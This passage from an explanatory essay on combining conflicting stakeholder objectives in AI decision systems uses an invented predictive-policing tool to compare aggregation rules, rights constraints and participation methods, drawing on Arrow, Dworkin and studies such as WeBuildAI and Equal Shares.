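Mill proposed in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that better-educated people should have more votes, because they would make better decisions. In the city, this argument would favour the police chief and the analysts. But they are experts on facts, such as how likely a man is to offend or whether visits reduce violence, and not on how bad a wrong flag is compared with a missed offender. David Estlund objects more broadly in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

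Knowledge might even favour the other side, since the flagged man may know that one of the arrests in his file was a case of mistaken identity. But LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that in predictive policing, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the model. The city should use everyone's knowledge to improve its estimates of gains and losses. If an expert in the test case knows that the visit makes nobody safer, that is a reason to correct the residents' 0.001, but not a reason to give the expert's objectives more weight than theirs.

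Responsibility can mean having to answer for a decision, and officials often claim the final say because they bear this responsibility. That is a reason to make them explain their choice, but it can also give them a reason to flag too many people, as the earlier example of officials' blame showed. Responsibility can also mean fault. A man with a recent conviction for violence may have less reason to complain about a visit than someone with a clean record, but his conviction can't justify treating him as guilty of an attack he hasn't committed.

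Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) defends leaving such questions to elected legislatures, because citizens disagree about justice in good faith and voting gives each of their opinions equal respect. In the test case, however, the residents would outvote the man by 10,000 to one. Votes aren't weighted by how much each person stands to lose, so the result could be the same even if he lost 500 units instead of 5. Some potential offenders are also too young to vote.

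A defender of elections can reply that a council votes on general rules and not on one man, and that many voters have a son or brother whom the tool might flag. The reply is weaker when the people flagged belong to a small and unpopular group.

Surveys of residents' preferences are not a substitute for an election. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that crowdsourcing moral judgments doesn't make an AI system's controversial outputs politically legitimate where people reasonably disagree.

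Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process, because developers need to be able to justify a system to the people it affects. Telling the flagged man that his neighbours outvoted him would be a weak justification. A better one would be that people like him helped to write the rule, and that he can refuse the visit and challenge his score. People may disagree about which process is fair, and a referendum could produce a different rule from a citizens' jury. But someone who loses under a process they accept has less reason to complain than someone who was never consulted.

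### Claims that limit the sum

All these approaches could in principle allow something to outweigh the man's loss. On another view, some claims limit what the city may do, whatever the total benefit. Nozick called such limits side constraints, and Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), described rights as trumps over the general welfare. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) argues that research on algorithmic fairness is mainly utilitarian and should move towards an ethics of duty, partly because utilitarian reasoning can overlook the intrinsic value of individuals.

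A person's claim not to be detained for a crime they haven't committed is a strong candidate for such a limit. Whether the limit applies depends on the kind of action the city takes, not only on how many units the man loses. If the city would respond to the flag by locking him up, it can't count the residents' reassurance as a reason to do so. If it would offer a visit he can refuse, it can go back to weighing gains and losses.

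Critics reply that every policy imposes some risk on innocent people. Ambulances sometimes hit pedestrians, and even careful courts sometimes convict the wrong person, so courts would have to close if everyone had a right to face no risk of wrongful detention.

This reply is right about risk, but courts and predictions differ in one way. A court that convicts an innocent man has made a mistake by its own standards, but a rule that detains potential offenders locks up people who haven't committed the crime in question even when every prediction is correct, so better accuracy would not remove the objection. Quarantine is a harder case for defenders of the limit, because it also confines people who have done nothing wrong. They can answer that an infected person can't choose not to be contagious, while a potential offender can choose not to attack anyone.

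The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk that a city can't avoid is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Design A wrongly flags 400 of the 9,800 people who will not offend. If the wrong flags were spread evenly, each of these people would have about a 4% chance of being wrongly flagged, in return for a safer city. If all 400 were in a district with 2,000 such people, the chance there would be 20%, and its residents could reasonably question whether the system works to their advantage.

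Courts have sometimes set weaker limits. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his high COMPAS score, and Loomis appealed partly because the tool's workings were secret. The state's supreme court rejected the appeal in 2016, reasoning that the score was only one part of the information before the judge. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, doubts that this is much protection, because people tend to defer to automated advice. Pruss also argues that using such scores in sentencing assumes that punishment exists to control crime rather than to give people what they deserve. A judge who rejects that assumption has a reason to ignore the score altogether.

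### When reassurance comes from prejudice

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 residents feel safer only because the man belongs to a minority they dislike. If the city leaves out their gains, the total falls from 10 to 4 and no longer outweighs his loss of 5. Leaving out gains that come from prejudice changes the decision whenever they make up more than half of the total.

Dworkin offered a reason to leave out external preferences, which concern what other people should get rather than one's own life. Counting these preferences means that a person's fate can depend on how much others respect or like them, which does not treat everyone as an equal.

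The argument also applies to kind preferences. If 20 friends want the police to leave the man alone, counting their wishes as well as his own interest gives him more weight than a man with no friends. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* makes a similar point about multiple counting, but would still count the happiness people feel at seeing others happy. On that view, the mother's distress counts if the police take her son away, but a stranger's detached wish for his welfare doesn't. If the same test applied to hostile feelings, it would count the 6,000 residents' relief because they really feel it, despite its ugly cause. Harsanyi avoided this result by excluding malice and other antisocial preferences from his sum.

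Goodin's essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986) defends filtering the preferences that go into a collective decision, as well as ruling out some of the results. A right might stop the city from detaining the man but still let it count his neighbours' contempt when deciding about a visit. A filter on preferences would remove the contempt from both decisions.

It is hard to decide who should judge which motives to filter out. A police department could dismiss residents' distrust of officers as prejudice, and a critic of the tool could dismiss every fear of crime in the same way. Many people also have mixed motives. The city could avoid judging motives by asking half its survey respondents to imagine the wrong flags in their own district and the other half to imagine them elsewhere. If people tolerate far more wrong flags elsewhere, their answers depend on who will bear the burden, and the city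 should rely on the answers about their own district.

### Can liberty and safety share a scale?

Every sum so far has measured the man's liberty and the residents' safety in the same units. Some philosophers deny that this is always possible. *Incommensurable Values*, an encyclopedia entry, discusses one form of incommensurability called trumping, in which any amount of one value outweighs every amount of another. Few people would accept this for liberty and safety. If liberty trumped safety, for example, a single unwanted visit would outweigh any number of murders.

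Joseph Raz described a subtler form. Someone who would betray a friend for enough money doesn't understand friendship, so refusing to name a price is part of valuing it. Refusing to trade an innocent person's freedom for other people's comfort may likewise be part of valuing liberty.

A city that has no common scale for liberty and safety can still rank its designs on each one separately. But Kenneth Arrow's work on voting implies that no general method can combine several such rankings into one without violating at least one reasonable condition. Designers therefore either assume that the values are comparable in some way or stop looking for a single best design.

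| Method | Use in the city | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Put a price on everything | Compare the money value of a wrong flag and a missed offender | People demand more to give something up than they would pay for it |
| Trade values directly | Accept up to 6.5 wrong flags to catch one more offender | The acceptable rate may change as wrong flags increase |
| Strengthen the weakest value | Choose the design whose worst-scoring value scores highest | A tiny loss on that value outweighs a huge gain on another |
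| Set minimum standards | Allow at most 200 wrong flags and require at least 50 offenders caught | Several designs may pass, or none |
| Redefine a value | Measure safety by shootings, not by offenders flagged | The new definition may weaken the value |
| Invent a new design | Offer help to anyone who asks, without a list | The new design may create new problems |

The last two methods have resolved some engineering disputes. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off an estuary, the Eastern Scheldt. Environmentalists and fishermen objected. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open except when a flood threatened, which would protect people while keeping most of the tide. Refrigerator makers faced a conflict between safety and the environment when they had to replace ozone-destroying coolants, because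 some of the greener alternatives were flammable. They eased it by defining safety as a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator instead of requiring a coolant that couldn't burn.

These methods work best together. The city could first use minimum standards to rule out designs that violate someone's basic claims, then look for new designs, and trade values against each other only among the designs that remain. Of the earlier designs, only B and D meet the standards in the table. But a cut-off of 200 wrong flags would also reject a design that made 201 and caught 150 offenders. The city should therefore base its firmest standards on moral obligations, such as not detaining anyone on a score alone, and treat round numbers as open to revision.

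### The case against optimising predictions

Careful weighting can't justify a tool that doesn't produce the gains its supporters expect. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem is common. It defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions, which is what the city tool does. According to the paper, part of the method's appeal is that it seems to take politics out of policy, because whatever predicts the outcome best becomes the rule.

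The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and picked eight consequential tools, including COMPAS and the Allegheny child-welfare algorithm. They tested each against seven objections:

- A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome a tool predicts may differ from what people care about.
- The data may not match the place where officials use the tool.
- People's futures are hard to predict.
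- Performance may differ between groups in ways that technical fixes can't cure.
- People may have no effective way to contest a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

The third objection applies to the Public Safety Assessment, the American pretrial tool. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool. Wang and colleagues say that its risk thresholds therefore lead to too much detention there. The sixth objection explains much of the harm in a scandal that brought down the Dutch government. An algorithm for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, who could not correct the data about them.

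Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of tool and objection. They conclude that developers should have to show that a tool isn't harmful, instead of leaving critics to show that it is. They called such tools "presumptively illegitimate" in an earlier draft, while in the published version they say that predictive optimisation "fails on its own terms".

The evidence is uneven. All seven findings about a life-insurance tool are partial or circumstantial, sometimes because the developer disclosed so little. The eight tools are also not a random sample, and the objections don't show that an officer's intuition would do better. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm. They also ask for less justification where the stakes are low, where people can go elsewhere, or where a decision hands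 out an opportunity rather than a burden. By that standard, the city's job programme needs less justification than its file for prosecutors.

Their alternatives include changing institutions so that help is less scarce, choosing by lottery among people who meet a minimum standard, and returning to simple categories. A lottery could suit the job programme, but they doubt that it would suit bail. Categories would let people see whether they qualify. For example, the city could offer a place to anyone under 25 who has been shot. However, well-organised groups may lobby for a category of their own.

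*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) instead calls advice to a decision-maker legitimate if its justification convinces the people it addresses and the adviser has looked for as many different counterarguments as possible. Under this standard, the city would need to seek out the flagged man's objections before choosing any weights. But convincing him that the process was fair would not show that the visits prevent violence.

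## Combining conflicting objectives into one decision rule

Once a city has agreed whose objectives count and by how much, it still needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning several people's preferences into one choice. Which rule it uses matters because two rules can lead to opposite choices from the same preferences.

Suppose the imagined city can detain people with high scores, offer them support (a visit and a place on the job programme), or go without the tool. Four groups rate each option from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The numbers are invented.

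| Option | People flagged | Families | Government | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Support | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| No tool | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The government rates support lowest because it costs money and officials would be blamed if a participant in the programme killed someone. Families give detention a middling 0.5 because some would miss the man and others are afraid of him.

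### Four rules, one set of scores

The weighted sum now adds up the groups' scores, each multiplied by that group's weight. If every weight is 1, detention has the highest total, 2.5.

The maximin rule selects the option under which the worst-off group does best. This is the row whose lowest score is highest, which here is having no tool.

The Nash product multiplies the groups' scores instead of adding them. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who derived a version of it in 1950 for bargaining between two people. Raising one group's score from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, and so does raising another's from 0.5 to 1.0, so a gain of a given size counts for more when it goes to a group with a low score. A score of zero from any group works as a veto because it makes the whole product zero.

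The Borda count uses only each group's ranking of the options. With m options, a group gives m − k points to the option it ranks kth. With three options, its favourite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none.

| Rule | Detention | Support | No tool | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.5 | 2.35 | 1.85 | Detention |
| Nash product | 0.045 | 0.101 | 0.045 | Support |
| Maximin (lowest score) | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.4 | No tool |
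| Borda points | 5 | 5 | 2 | Detention and support tie |

Unequal votes break the Borda tie. If the people flagged get 40% of the votes and each other group gets 20%, support wins by an average of 1.4 points to 1.0. If the government gets the 40% instead, detention wins by the same margin.

The maximin result looks odd. The rule rejects support because of the government's 0.35, yet nobody would normally call a city government worse off than a man in a cell. A government arguably has no welfare of its own, and residents already count as taxpayers. If the city drops the government's column, all four rules choose support, so the list of stakeholders matters more than the rule in this example.

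Ruling out detention in advance also helps. If a city treats freedom from detention as a constraint rather than as another score, two options remain, and every rule except maximin ranks support higher.

### Comparing one group's scores with another's

The sum assumes that 0.1 means the same amount of good or harm to every group. Suppose the people flagged have twice as much at stake as their scores reflect, because they could lose years of their lives. Doubling their scores gives totals of 2.6 for detention, 2.95 for support and 2.35 for no tool, so support now has the highest total. Any increase above 30% in their scores would change the result.

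In a weighted sum, doubling a group's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight. Two council members could therefore agree that everyone counts equally and still disagree about detention if one thinks the scores understate what a prisoner loses.

Doubling one group's scores does not change the Nash product's choice, because it doubles every option's product. But the choice does depend on where each scale starts. Adding 0.3 to all three scores from the people flagged would make the Nash product pick detention, though it would not change the sum's choice. Maximin depends on both the size and the starting point of each scale, so it would choose support if the scores from the people flagged were half as large. Only the Borda count depends on neither, because it discards the information that the people flagged care a great deal.

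The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Yet people make such comparisons constantly. A nurse who treats a broken leg before a sprained wrist has made one, and few people would call it arbitrary. It is harder to measure satisfaction precisely enough to add it up across people.

One common fix is to rescale every group's scores so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the city, this makes detention and support tie at 2.25 each. This seemingly neutral step assumes that every group has the same amount to gain or lose, which is hard to believe when a man faces jail and a neighbour would feel a little safer. It is better to use a common unit where one exists, such as days of liberty, and to report how far the scales can move before the choice changes. The council could then debate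 whether the people flagged have at least 30% more at stake than their scores imply, which is easier to discuss than utility in general.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A city that doesn't trust such comparisons might prefer to use rankings alone. Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) sets a limit on that approach. Arrow looked for a rule that could take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a consistent ranking for the group. The rule had to meet three conditions:

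- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all this.

The Borda count fails the second condition. Residents in the city rank detention first, support second and no tool last. If they came to prefer no tool to support, support would lose a point and detention would win by 5 to 4, even though nobody had changed their mind about whether detention or support is better.

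Residents could also pretend to have changed their minds to get detention. If families responded by pretending to prefer no tool to detention, all three options would tie at 4 points. The city might then end up with an option that no group ranks first.

Majority voting on each pair of options meets all three conditions but may not produce a consistent ranking. With three voters, one majority can prefer detention to support, another can prefer support to no tool, and a third majority can prefer no tool to detention.

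There are several ways around the theorem. It applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and real disagreements often involve a narrower range. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting works when the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. The number of people to visit could fit this pattern, since someone who wants 200 visits will probably prefer 300 to 500. The choice between detention, support and no tool doesn't fit, because each option is some group's last choice, so none can be in the middle of the line.

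Another way out is to use more information than rankings contain. Sums and maximin can satisfy conditions like Arrow's because they compare how much people gain or lose. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough if the measurements can't be compared between people. The city must therefore accept some comparison of welfare between people, limit the kinds of disagreement its rule must handle, or give up one of Arrow's conditions. Giving up the second condition is often tolerable. The result can then depend on which options are on the ballot, so someone other than the police department should check that list.

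### Models that vote for people

A charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, took part in an unusually complete trial of the Borda count. Shops and caterers offer the charity surplus food, its staff choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers deliver the food. On a busy day, one staff member might place more than 100 donations. A fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of all donations, often because staff chose whatever was convenient. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but it also favours recipients with less need, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas.

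*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the charity's stakeholders spent a year designing an algorithm to recommend recipients. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary organisations, which differed in travel time, local poverty, food access, time since the last donation and a few other factors. A program then modelled that person's priorities from the answers. The researchers left out organisations' types and addresses because participants might have guessed clients' race, gender or age from them and been prejudiced as a result.

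Many participants then also wrote an explicit scoring rule. The 15 who stayed to the end saw each model's results for 50 new pairs and chose the model that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model. One man chose his own rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

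When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. A member of staff sees the top 12 and makes the final choice. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the system's designers, calls this approach virtual democracy. It also argues for using Borda with imperfect models, because errors in the models are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true Borda scores are far enough apart. That reasoning doesn't apply to a close contest, such as the city's tie between detention and support.

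All but one participant thought a group's voting power should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the voting power that participants proposed for each group, then split each group's votes evenly among its models.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
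| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people asked gave staff the largest share because staff run the operation and know it best. Nearly all gave donors the smallest share, or one tied for smallest, and the donors agreed because their part ends when the food leaves the building. In the city, the same criteria of knowledge and involvement would favour the police over the people flagged.

The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know where their food comes from, so they lack the experience to judge how a delivery rule affects everyone else. The charity also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, and the researchers planned to include clients later. The first reason is weak, because clients who know nothing about dispatching may still know a good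 deal about living far from a shop that sells fresh food, and food access was one of the factors in the models. The participants were also nearly all white, which the researchers attributed to relying on volunteers.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018, using models from all 23 participants. The Gini index in the table measures inequality and ranges from 0, when every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one organisation gets them all.

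| Measure | Staff's actual choices | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the least-served half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where donations went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where donations went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. This suggests that the charity's old pattern was not necessary for efficiency. Staff seem to have picked organisations they remembered, and the researchers say the skew was not deliberate.

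The test was a simulation that applied only some of the constraints staff had faced, such as opening hours and the types of food an organisation could take. An organisation that would have turned a donation down still received it. The researchers compared the algorithm with staff and with random choice, but not with a version that gave every group equal votes, so it is unclear whether giving staff 46% of the votes changed anything. It may not have changed much, because every group's average model put distance among its top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need.

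Some of the most useful results came before any votes were counted. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned that many did not. Staff also found that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, though she still considered the algorithm fair. Seven participants wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top 12 often included none of them. Borda tends to pick options that many voters find acceptable. This may suit sharing out bread, but it can hide how much the groups disagree.

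Lee and colleagues think participants had little to gain by distorting their answers, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. The city would not have this protection when choosing between detention and support, because everyone would know the options in advance.

### Choosing the rule by its results

The charity's researchers fixed the rule in advance. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) instead try several rules on past data and keep the one that performs best.

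Their framework adds a step to ordinary prediction. A model first estimates how likely each outcome o is if the decision-maker takes action a. Each stakeholder i has a reward function Rᵢ, which gives a score from 0 to 1 to every combination of action and outcome. The stakeholder's expected reward from the action is

Eᵢ(a) = Σ P(o | a) × Rᵢ(a, o)

Suppose a man has a 20% chance of offending if the city offers him support, and residents would rate that decision 0.2 if he offends and 0.7 if he doesn't. Their expected reward is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6, as shown in the first table.

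A compromise function then uses everyone's expected rewards to pick an action. Maximin and proportional fairness are two examples. Proportional fairness adds up the logarithms of the rewards and always makes the same choice as the Nash product. The next table applies three other compromise functions to the city's scores. Two of them need a fallback, which is what each group gets if there is no agreement. The natural fallback here is having no tool.

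| Compromise function | Method | Choice in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | Multiply each group's gain over the fallback | No tool |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Find each group's gain as a share of the most it could gain, and maximise the smallest share | No tool |
| Compromise programming | Minimise the distance from every group's ideal | Detention, if each group's ideal is its favourite of the three options; support, if the ideal is a score of 1 |

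Both bargaining rules keep the fallback of having no tool, because detention would make the people flagged worse off and support would make the government worse off. Whoever chooses the fallback therefore has a lot of power. If the fallback were detaining everyone with a high score, the people flagged would have almost nothing to lose, and any release would count as a gain for them.

Vineis and colleagues choose between these functions by rating each on measures such as accuracy, profit and fairness. They rescale every measure so that the worst function scores 0 and the best scores 1, then add up the scores using weights that the user supplies. The process was supposed to find an alternative to a weighted sum, but it ends with one, and the weights need not come from the stakeholders.

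The rescaling causes a problem like the one Arrow's second condition rules out. Suppose function A earns a bank 10 and scores 0.6 on fairness, while B earns 8 and scores 0.9. If these are the only candidates, each gets a 1 on one measure and a 0 on the other, and they tie when the measures have equal weight. If we add a function C that earns nothing and scores 0.6 on fairness, B's rescaled profit rises from 0 to 0.8, and B wins. An analyst could therefore change the winner by adding candidates that nobody would use.

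The first of the paper's two case studies uses records from Lending Club, an American lending company. The possible actions are to grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the borrower may repay in full, in part or not at all. The stakeholders are a bank that wants profit, an applicant who wants the loan, and a regulator who wants stable lending and access to credit for vulnerable people. Strategies that followed the prediction alone, or served only one stakeholder, tended to do well on accuracy but worse on equal treatment of different groups. Compromise functions did better across the full range of measures. More training data and a more powerful model raised accuracy and profit for the strategies without compromise, but did not bring similar gains on the other measures. When the researchers made the bank and the applicant more selfish, performance and fairness conflicted more.

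The second case uses data from an experiment that tested whether home visits raise infants' cognitive test scores. The stakeholders are a healthcare provider concerned about costs, a policymaker who also cares about equity, and a parent who wants the child to do well. A strategy that maximises total test scores recommends visits for every family, so a provider that can't afford them all can't follow it. The framework lets a user compare how many children would receive visits under each compromise function and how the benefits would be distributed across groups.

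No bank, applicant, regulator or parent took part in either study. The researchers wrote the reward functions from simple assumptions about what each party wants, and added random noise. They say that the experiments are illustrative and that rewards should ideally come from real stakeholders. A city still can't judge from the results how well the framework would represent anyone. Unsurprisingly, functions that take a fairness-minded regulator into account also score better on fairness than a strategy that ignores one.

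Shrinking one party's reward scale doesn't affect the decision under the Nash product, but it can under maximin and compromise programming, as it did in the city. The paper describes limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 as a harmless convention that makes stakeholders comparable, but a 0 might mean one bad loan among thousands for a bank and the loss of a home for an applicant.

Officials could try every available rule and keep whichever one recommends what they already wanted. The city can guard against this by testing the rules on invented cases, discussing the results in public, and committing to one rule before anyone applies it to real people. Looking at examples first is important because few people could guess from the formula alone that maximin would reject the support programme because of the government's 0.35.

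### Giving a minority its share

All the rules so far pick one winner, so a minority can lose every decision to the same majority even though everyone's vote counts equally. A city dividing up money can avoid this by giving each person a share of the budget to spend.

Suppose ten residents have $100,000 for preventing violence. Six of them support all five proposed patrol schemes, and the other four support both proposed youth projects. Each proposal costs $20,000. If the city funds the proposals with the most votes until the money runs out, all five patrol schemes win and the youth projects get nothing.

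The Method of Equal Shares, a voting rule from the 2020s, gives each resident $10,000 of virtual money. A proposal wins only if its supporters can pay for it together. The rule starts with the proposal that costs its supporters least for each unit of support. The six residents who want patrols first spend all their money on three schemes, paying $3,333 each per scheme. The other four then spend theirs on the two youth projects, paying $5,000 each per project. Patrols get 60% of the money and youth projects get 40%, in proportion to the number of residents who support each.

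*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) adapts this method for a cultural fund in Winterthur, Switzerland. Each year, a committee of residents drawn by lot gives away about 400,000 Swiss francs. In 2025, its 38 members considered 121 proposals. After the previous year's round, members had complained that they didn't know whether to vote for what they enjoyed or for what would be good for the city, so the new system let them do both.

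The members first agreed on eight aims and gave each a weight, from 19% for curiosity and learning down to 6% for tradition and history. They also voted on what share of the budget to allocate to the aims. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80% but averaged almost exactly half, so half of the virtual money went to individual members and half to the aims. On decision day, small groups discussed how well the proposals served each aim and awarded them points for that aim. Each member then spread 20 personal points across at least three proposals. Afterwards the software produced receipts showing who had paid for what.

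| Method | Projects funded | Average grant (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Most personal points first | 35 | 10,855 |
| Most group points first | 33 | 11,476 |
| Komitee Equal Shares | 43 | 8,812 |

All three methods would have spent nearly the same total. Yang and Scheurer also report that the 43 projects served the eight aims better, with a total score of 86 compared with about 70 for the other two lists. But a longer list has a higher total, and the score per project is about 2 for all three. The method would have funded more small projects of roughly the same quality.

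It is less clear whether the procedure protected minorities, because the comparison counts projects, not members who got nothing they had voted for. Yang and Scheurer say it is debatable whether the result is strictly proportional, since the aims have unequal budgets. The published procedure also funds the affordable proposal with the strongest support first, whereas the original method picks the one with the lowest price per unit of support, so proofs about the original may not apply.

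Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their chance to take part, including one who felt clearly in the minority. However, several did not understand how the software reached its result, and ten said that it had influenced their choices. Some sensibly withheld points from proposals that already had plenty of support from the groups, so the points don't simply reflect what people like.

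Equal shares suit things a city can divide, such as grants or places on a programme. The city could use equal shares to decide which kinds of prevention to pay for, but not whether prosecutors may open the file, because that answer must be the same for everyone.

Another way to keep minority views visible is to group people by their priorities instead of averaging everyone's together. If half the city puts a weight of 0.9 on safety and half puts 0.1, the average of 0.5 matches nobody's view. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that sorts people into clusters with similar priorities. People compare pairs of action sequences, saying which serves a given value better and which they prefer overall. From these comparisons, the algorithm learns one shared measure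 of how well an action serves each value and a separate set of weights for each cluster, along with a policy to suit each set of weights. It looks for clusters that match their members' preferences closely but differ from one another, so that it doesn't put everyone in a cluster of their own.

The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated people in two small artificial worlds. In one, 15 firefighters had five different ways of weighing professional practice against saving lives at any cost. The algorithm grouped them into four or five clusters. The clusters' weights ordered 96.8% of the test pairs as their members would, compared with 92.2% for an existing method. In the other, 28 people weighed a car's progress against safety and comfort in 14 different ways. The algorithm used only four to six clusters and matched 90.8% of preferences, barely more than the existing method's 89.0%. Some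 clusters also ended up with identical policies.

No real people took part in these tests, and the method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. That may be true of comfort in a car. In the city, an officer may take "safety" to mean fewer shootings, while a young man may take it to include not being stopped on the way home. If the algorithm averaged those meanings before forming clusters, the clusters would not reflect this disagreement.

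A separate policy for each cluster works well for a product that can treat its users differently. But a city has to make a single decision about whether to detain a man, even if the police chief and the man's brother favor different policies. The city could still use the clusters before combining objectives, to find out whether a compromise would satisfy most people moderately or leave one group with nothing.

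If every option leaves some group with nothing, the city may need a new option. Procaccia describes a method called generative social choice, in which a language model writes new proposals. Given a group's survey answers and a number r, the model tries to write the statement that makes the r-th most satisfied member as satisfied as possible. Setting r at 100 in a city survey would produce a proposal that at least 100 people like, even if thousands of others don't, so a minority of that size could get its own proposal. The mathematical guarantees apply only if the model predicts people's reactions perfectly, so the city would have to ask the people each proposal was written for whether they would accept it.

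## Who controls the process, and who can stop it

A city that asks residents whether they would accept a proposal has to decide what happens if they say no, and most of the methods described so far don't require it to do anything. Residents can rank designs, set weights and cast votes, but the police department still chooses which designs they see and whether to act on their answers. It also decides whether to have a tool at all, unless someone else can stop it.

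### From giving an opinion to running the project

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article about American urban planning, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. At the bottom, officials use meetings to win people over. In the middle, they inform people or ask for opinions without promising to act on them. At the top, citizens share power or run the programme themselves.

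Participation in software design began fairly high up this ladder. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where researchers worked with trade unions whose members feared that computers would replace or deskill them. An employer who ignored those workers could expect trouble from the union, but a man with a high score in the imagined city has no union to act for him.

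Delgado, Yang and colleagues use four levels in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. The table applies them to the city.

| Level | What stakeholders do | Example in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give preferences for designers to interpret | Residents fill in a survey about designs A and B |
| Include | Discuss options that someone else has set | Residents debate A and B with the analysts |
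| Collaborate | Help create the options | Residents and analysts work out a design that keeps scores from prosecutors |
| Own | Run the process and decide the outcome | A residents' board decides whether to have a tool |

The researchers then examined 80 papers whose authors said they had involved stakeholders in designing an AI system.

| What stakeholders could do | Papers, out of 80 |
|---|---|
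| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Advise on the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its cut-off | 8 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |

Nine in ten projects therefore did not let the people they consulted choose the objective or the cut-off. Project leaders also picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Even the Pittsburgh food charity, which let stakeholders propose how much voting power each group should have, did not ask them whether to use an algorithm.

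The zero in the table is less damning than it looks, partly because the review covered only papers that describe the design of an AI system. A community that had talked researchers out of building one would rarely appear in such a paper. Delgado and colleagues also want each project to state how much power it offers stakeholders, but they don't claim that every project should hand them ownership.

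Their interviews with 12 of the papers' authors help explain why most offered so little. Managers set the targets, grants ran out, and universities rewarded quick publication. One researcher had started with the people who were easiest to contact, and regretted leaving out those the project was meant to benefit. Another doubted that companies would change their plans because of what participants wanted.

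### What companies do with the advice

Organisations that publish guidance on responsible AI ask for much more than this. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to shift power over decisions towards affected communities.

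To compare this advice with practice, the researchers surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Each survey participant answered most of the questions about one real system. In the survey, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public, so at most about one in seven of the systems that affected the public had involved it. For people who are affected by a system but don't use it, the figures were 32% and 11%. Expecting a system to affect a group made no significant difference to whether developers involved that group.

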